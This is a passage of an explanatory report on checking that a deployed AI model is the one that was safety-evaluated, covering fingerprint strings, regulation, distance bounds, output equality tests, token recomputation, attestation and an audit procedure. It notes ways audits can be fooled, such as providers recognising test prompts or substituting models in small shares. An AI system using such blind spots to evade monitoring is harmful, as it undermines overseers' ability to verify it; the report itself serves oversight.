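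OpenAI's API has offered a finer identifier, a string called system_fingerprint that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings for six model names between March and May 2026, always using the same prompt, seed and account and a temperature of zero. Even the name that varied least, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different strings, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its answers. The general name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different strings.

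The snapshot's behavior didn't necessarily change 37 times. A new string may reflect a different chip or a software update, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the string covers, so an evaluator who sees a new one can't tell whether the old results still apply. The strings do carry some information, since "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 strings with the August 2024 snapshot it pointed to. But OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

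### What the rules require after a change

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping their model documentation up to date (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). The code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), calls for evaluation throughout the model's life cycle. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample company policy based mainly on this chapter, includes a section on updating the model's safety report. The rules took effect in August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026.

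The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", not to the systems built around them, so it is unclear whether it covers changes to prompts, filters and routing. Abraham and Bucknall find that the rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt needs no training, so it could change a model's behavior considerably without coming near such a threshold.

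In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose any "substantial modification", according to Ristea and Mavroudis. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). That paper surveys 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

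Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. The component trigger looks easiest to apply because it needs no measurement. The drift trigger needs a threshold, which is hard to set because some prompts exaggerate tiny changes. A company could also keep its model's answers steady on the official prompts while they drift on others. Rotating the prompts, as Abraham and Bucknall recommend, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

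They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it through broader bans on building competing products.

### How much a small distance guarantees

Suppose an evaluator could show that the deployed model N is close to the evaluated model M. Let B be any set of answers, such as all answers that reveal a password. TV is the largest difference in probability for any event, so for every prompt x in the stated class,

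|N(B|x) − M(B|x)| ≤ TV(M(·|x), N(·|x)) ≤ d(M, N).

If the worst-case distance d(M, N) is at most ε, the probability of any behavior on any of these prompts differs by at most ε between M and N. This transfer bound lets an evaluator apply M's results to N. If M failed 0.1% of the time and ε is 1%, N fails at most 1.1% of the time on the same prompts.

That is still eleven times the evaluated rate. The bound adds ε to the failure rate no matter how small that rate is, so it is weak for rare failures. To guarantee that a rate of 0.1% no more than doubles, ε must be 0.1% or less. A limit on the Hellinger divergence h² can be more useful, because it implies that the square root of the failure rate rises by at most h. If h² is 0.0001, TV can be as high as about 1%, but a failure rate of 0.1% can rise only to (√0.001 + 0.01)², or 0.17%.

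The bound covers only what the measurement included, which may be no more than the first token of each answer.

The main difficulty is establishing ε. A search for distinguishing prompts gives a lower bound on the worst-case distance, but the guarantee requires an upper bound, and in theory two models can differ in ways that no efficient test can detect. Even a single prompt can require many answers. For the heads-or-tails prompt, ruling out a TV above 5% took about 740 answers from each model, and ruling out a TV above 1% takes about 18,500 from each.

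An evaluator who knows which failure to look for can measure it directly, with much less work than measuring a distance takes. Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 test prompts to the deployed model and investigates if at least four answers fail. This happens 1.9% of the time if the failure rate is still 0.1%, and 99.5% of the time if it has risen to 1.1%. But a distance covers every behavior at once, including failures that nobody thought to test for.

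### Why the guarantee weakens over many steps

An agent makes many decisions in one task, and the result of each becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose M and N run on the same task, with their random draws coordinated so that they choose the same action as often as possible. At each step, if they have matched so far, they choose different actions with probability at most ε. They therefore match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the probability of any outcome of the whole run differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. The table uses an ε of 1% and an assumed failure rate of 0.1% for M's runs.

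| Steps | Largest change in any outcome's probability | Highest possible failure rate for N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 95% | 95% |

A real pair of models could come close to these limits. If N has a 1% chance at each step of deleting a file it shouldn't, and M never does this, 63% of N's 100-step runs will include such a deletion. Keeping the increase below one percentage point over 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.01%.

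An average distance of 1% gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the change in the average failure rate over the distribution of prompts on which it was measured, but the whole difference may lie in 1% of those prompts. A customer who sends mostly such prompts could see the failure rate go from zero to nearly 100%. An agent's own actions can also lead it to such prompts, because they determine what it reads next.

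One kind of average works for agents. The evaluator averages the distance between M and N over the situations that M reaches at each step, then adds up the averages for all the steps. The total limits how much the probability of any outcome of the run can change, because N follows one of M's paths until the two first act differently. If the average is 0.01% at each of 100 steps, the limit is 1%. This holds only if the deployed agent gets the same mix of tasks as in the evaluation.

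### What misleads tests of the answers

An equality test can reject an endpoint that serves the right weights. *AgentProv* tested five small open models with three different system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. It compared each of the 15 versions with the same model without a system message. Model Equality Testing rejected 10 of the 15 (67%), and the rank test by Zhu and colleagues rejected 8 (53%). Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models when the system message was just a single space. AgentProv's own test, which compares only the tools a model picks, rejected 1 of the 15.

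These rates are rough because they come from only 15 comparisons, but the problem is probably common. The researchers also scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% had token counts that didn't match the model's official chat template.

These rejections are false positives for someone who only wants to know whether the weights are the same. But if the evaluation used no system prompt and the provider has since added one, users have a different system from the one the evaluator tested, and it may refuse different requests. AgentProv's test would usually miss this change. It is better for detecting a swapped model, while a text-based test is better for detecting any change in what users read.

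How much the settings affect the test depends on the model. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models, but not the models, and ran their test 100 times for each change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under every minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time under moderate changes, such as a request for answers in lowercase. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how a model reacts to changes in settings before interpreting a rejection.

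Other methods miss real changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 texts from each version. Every classifier scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either, because their answers named only a model family and a developer, and a system prompt could often change those answers.

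### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only part of its traffic to another model, perhaps when its servers are busy. Let λ be the share of requests that go to a substitute S. The user then sees the mixture

N(y|x) = (1 − λ) M(y|x) + λ S(y|x).

Subtracting this from M(y|x) leaves λ(M(y|x) − S(y|x)). Every gap between the two distributions shrinks by the same factor, so

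TV(M, N) = λ × TV(M, S)

on every prompt.

The effect on the number of answers needed depends on the prompt. The table shows how many answers an observer who knows both distributions needs for 95% accuracy.

| How often each model gives a certain answer | S handles every request | S handles 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| M 50%, S 90% | 12 | about 1,700 |
| M never, S 40% | 5 | 57 |

In the first row, the observer has to detect a small shift in how often a common answer appears, which takes roughly 1/λ² times as many requests. In the second row, a single answer that the reference never gives is enough, so the number of requests grows only by a factor of about 1/λ. Prompts with such answers are therefore especially useful when an evaluator suspects partial substitution.

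AgentProv simulated audits of 1,000 requests each, in which a smaller model handled some of the requests. The test detected GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o when the smaller model handled 60% of the requests, but not when it handled half. It detected GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4 at 70%, but not at 60%.

A substitute model can matter for safety even when its share of the traffic is too small to detect. If the evaluated model M fails 0.1% of the time, the substitute S fails 20% of the time, and S handles a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all the failures come from S.

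Miao and colleagues go further and estimate λ. They designed their method for relays, services that pass users' requests on to other companies' models. The auditor first stores 1,000 answers from the official model to each of five multiple-choice prompts, which cost between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models they priced. Each audit then collects 50 answers per prompt from the relay, runs a chi-square test on each prompt and combines the five p-values with the formula

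T = average of tan[π(½ − p)].

The formula gives a very small p-value a large weight, so one revealing prompt can produce a small combined p-value even when the other four are uninformative. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

If the relay fails, the auditor tries every candidate substitute with every value of λ and picks the pair that makes the relay's answers most probable. In simulations with an equal mixture of two models, the typical error in λ was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. These simulations assumed the share λ was constant, the substitute was on the list and the stored profiles were exact. Miao and colleagues haven't yet tested the estimate on a live service that mixes models.

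The estimate also describes only the requests the auditor sent. A provider that recognizes test traffic may treat it differently from other traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping two sets of prompts, a public set that lets anyone repeat the check and a private set that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

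### Recomputing the provider's answers

A verifier who has the weights can check individual tokens instead of comparing distributions. Karvonen and colleagues do this with DiFR, which uses the random numbers behind each answer. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T gᵢ,

where zᵢ is the score, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this gives each token exactly its usual probability. The noise comes from the random seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it.

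Suppose "red" has a score of 2.0 and "blue" 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should have returned "blue". The DiFR score for this token is zero if it did, or 0.3, the gap between the totals, if it returned "red". Rounding differences can reverse a near-tie but rarely a large gap, so the verifier averages the DiFR scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on various chips.

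In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest setups. DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the verifier had to allow for different chips, the basic version failed to reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on a mixture-of-experts model, but other ways of combining the scores fixed this.

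The check takes little compute because the verifier can process a finished text in one pass, which is faster than writing it, and needs only a sample of the traffic. But it requires the weights, the seed, the provider's sampling method and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt. Outsiders can therefore run it on open models, while for closed ones the developer would have to run it or share the weights with a trusted verifier. At temperature zero the seed isn't needed, so anyone with an open model's weights can spot-check a provider today, although a successful check then covers only requests at temperature zero.

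A second version can detect 4-bit quantization from as few as two tokens. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity, and the verifier compares it with its own. A match confirms that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Trusted hardware lets outsiders check the configuration without seeing the weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's operator can't alter it unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out how such a system can identify itself, a process called attestation:

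1. The chip computes hashes of the software, the weights, the prompt template and the important settings.
2. It signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. An independent verifier compares them with a public list of approved hashes.

Each answer can then carry a signature that ties it to this configuration. Any change to the measured parts, disclosed or not, changes the hash.

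Attestation proves which configuration ran, as long as the chip is secure and the provider doesn't control the whole attestation process, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator tested that configuration. For that, the evaluator needs the hash from the evaluation itself, ideally obtained by running the evaluation on the same kind of hardware. Otherwise the evaluator has only the provider's word that the approved hash belongs to the configuration described in the safety report. Attestation also doesn't cover filters or routing outside the protected environment.

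Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising because it slows models down much less than cryptographic proofs do, but it requires special equipment and providers willing to adopt it. Adoption is limited so far. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon both sell protected computing environments, but neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers them for model answers through its API.

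Zero-knowledge proofs need neither special chips nor trust in the provider. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that a computation used those weights. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and another that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion. At the faster rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

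| Evidence | What a pass shows | Who needs the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The test found no difference on the prompts it used | Only the provider, if the evaluator has stored answers | Often less than a dollar |
| DiFR | The checked tokens fit the stated weights, settings and seed | Provider and verifier | One extra pass over the checked text |
| Trusted hardware | Signed answers came from the measured configuration | Provider | Special chips, engineering and key management |
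| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation used the committed weights | Provider | 13 to 44 minutes per token in the examples above |

### The case for output tests

Output tests give the weakest proof of identity, but an evaluator can run them now, without the provider's help. They also cover everything between the user and the model, including filters and routing that other methods may leave out. The audit of OpenRouter endpoints needed only questions and token counts to find Gemma 4 being served as Llama 4 Maverick.

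They can also detect faults that attestation would miss. Karvonen and colleagues describe one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. If a provider had approved software with this bug, the hash would have matched every time, even though the answers had got worse.

It is probably more common for a routine software update to change the hash without noticeably affecting the answers. Attestation can't show whether the evaluation's results still apply after such an update, and repeating the whole evaluation every time would be expensive. An output test can help decide whether to repeat it. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to hide a change, and output tests for continuous monitoring.

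### A procedure for evaluators

At evaluation, the evaluator records the exact model name, date, region, settings, system prompt, tools and the token counts that the API reports, plus any hashes or seeds the provider can supply. The evaluator also saves 500 answers to each of 20 short prompts, collected over several days, and keeps half the prompts private. The prompts should include both ordinary requests and ones sensitive to small changes in the model, such as prompts on which two tokens nearly tie.

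The evaluator can also use these answers to find out in advance what the test can detect. The evaluator replaces 10% of a batch with answers from a cheaper model, runs the test, and repeats this with many different batches. The share of batches that the test rejects is its power against that substitution. The evaluator can do the same with answers collected under a different system prompt to measure how sensitive the test is to a change in settings.

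At release, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary account and runs the equality test. They also repeat 1,000 of the original safety tests and count the failures. If the weights are available, a DiFR check on a few thousand tokens gives stronger evidence about the model itself.

Afterwards, a lightweight monitor can run every hour, and the full equality test can run every month and after any announced change. Each check should compare new answers with those from the evaluation, not just with last month's.

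The wording of the evaluator's report should match the evidence:

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The API returns the expected model name | "The provider states that this is the evaluated snapshot." |
| The equality test finds no difference | "We found no difference on these 20 prompts. The test would have detected 10% substitution by model S in 90% of trials." |
| The equality test finds a difference | "The service no longer answers these prompts as the evaluated system did. We don't know the cause." |
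| The repeated safety tests produce no failures | "With 95% confidence, the service fails fewer than 0.3% of tests of this kind." |
| The DiFR check passes | "The answers we checked are consistent with the evaluated weights and settings." |
| The attestation matches | "Answers with a valid signature came from the configuration we evaluated, provided that the hardware is secure." |

The 90% is a placeholder for the power the evaluator measured. If the equality test finds a difference but the repeated safety tests go well, the evaluator should report both results. The system has changed, but the failures the evaluator tested for haven't become much more common. Other failures may have become more common, so the provider should explain the change before anyone relies on the rest of the evaluation.
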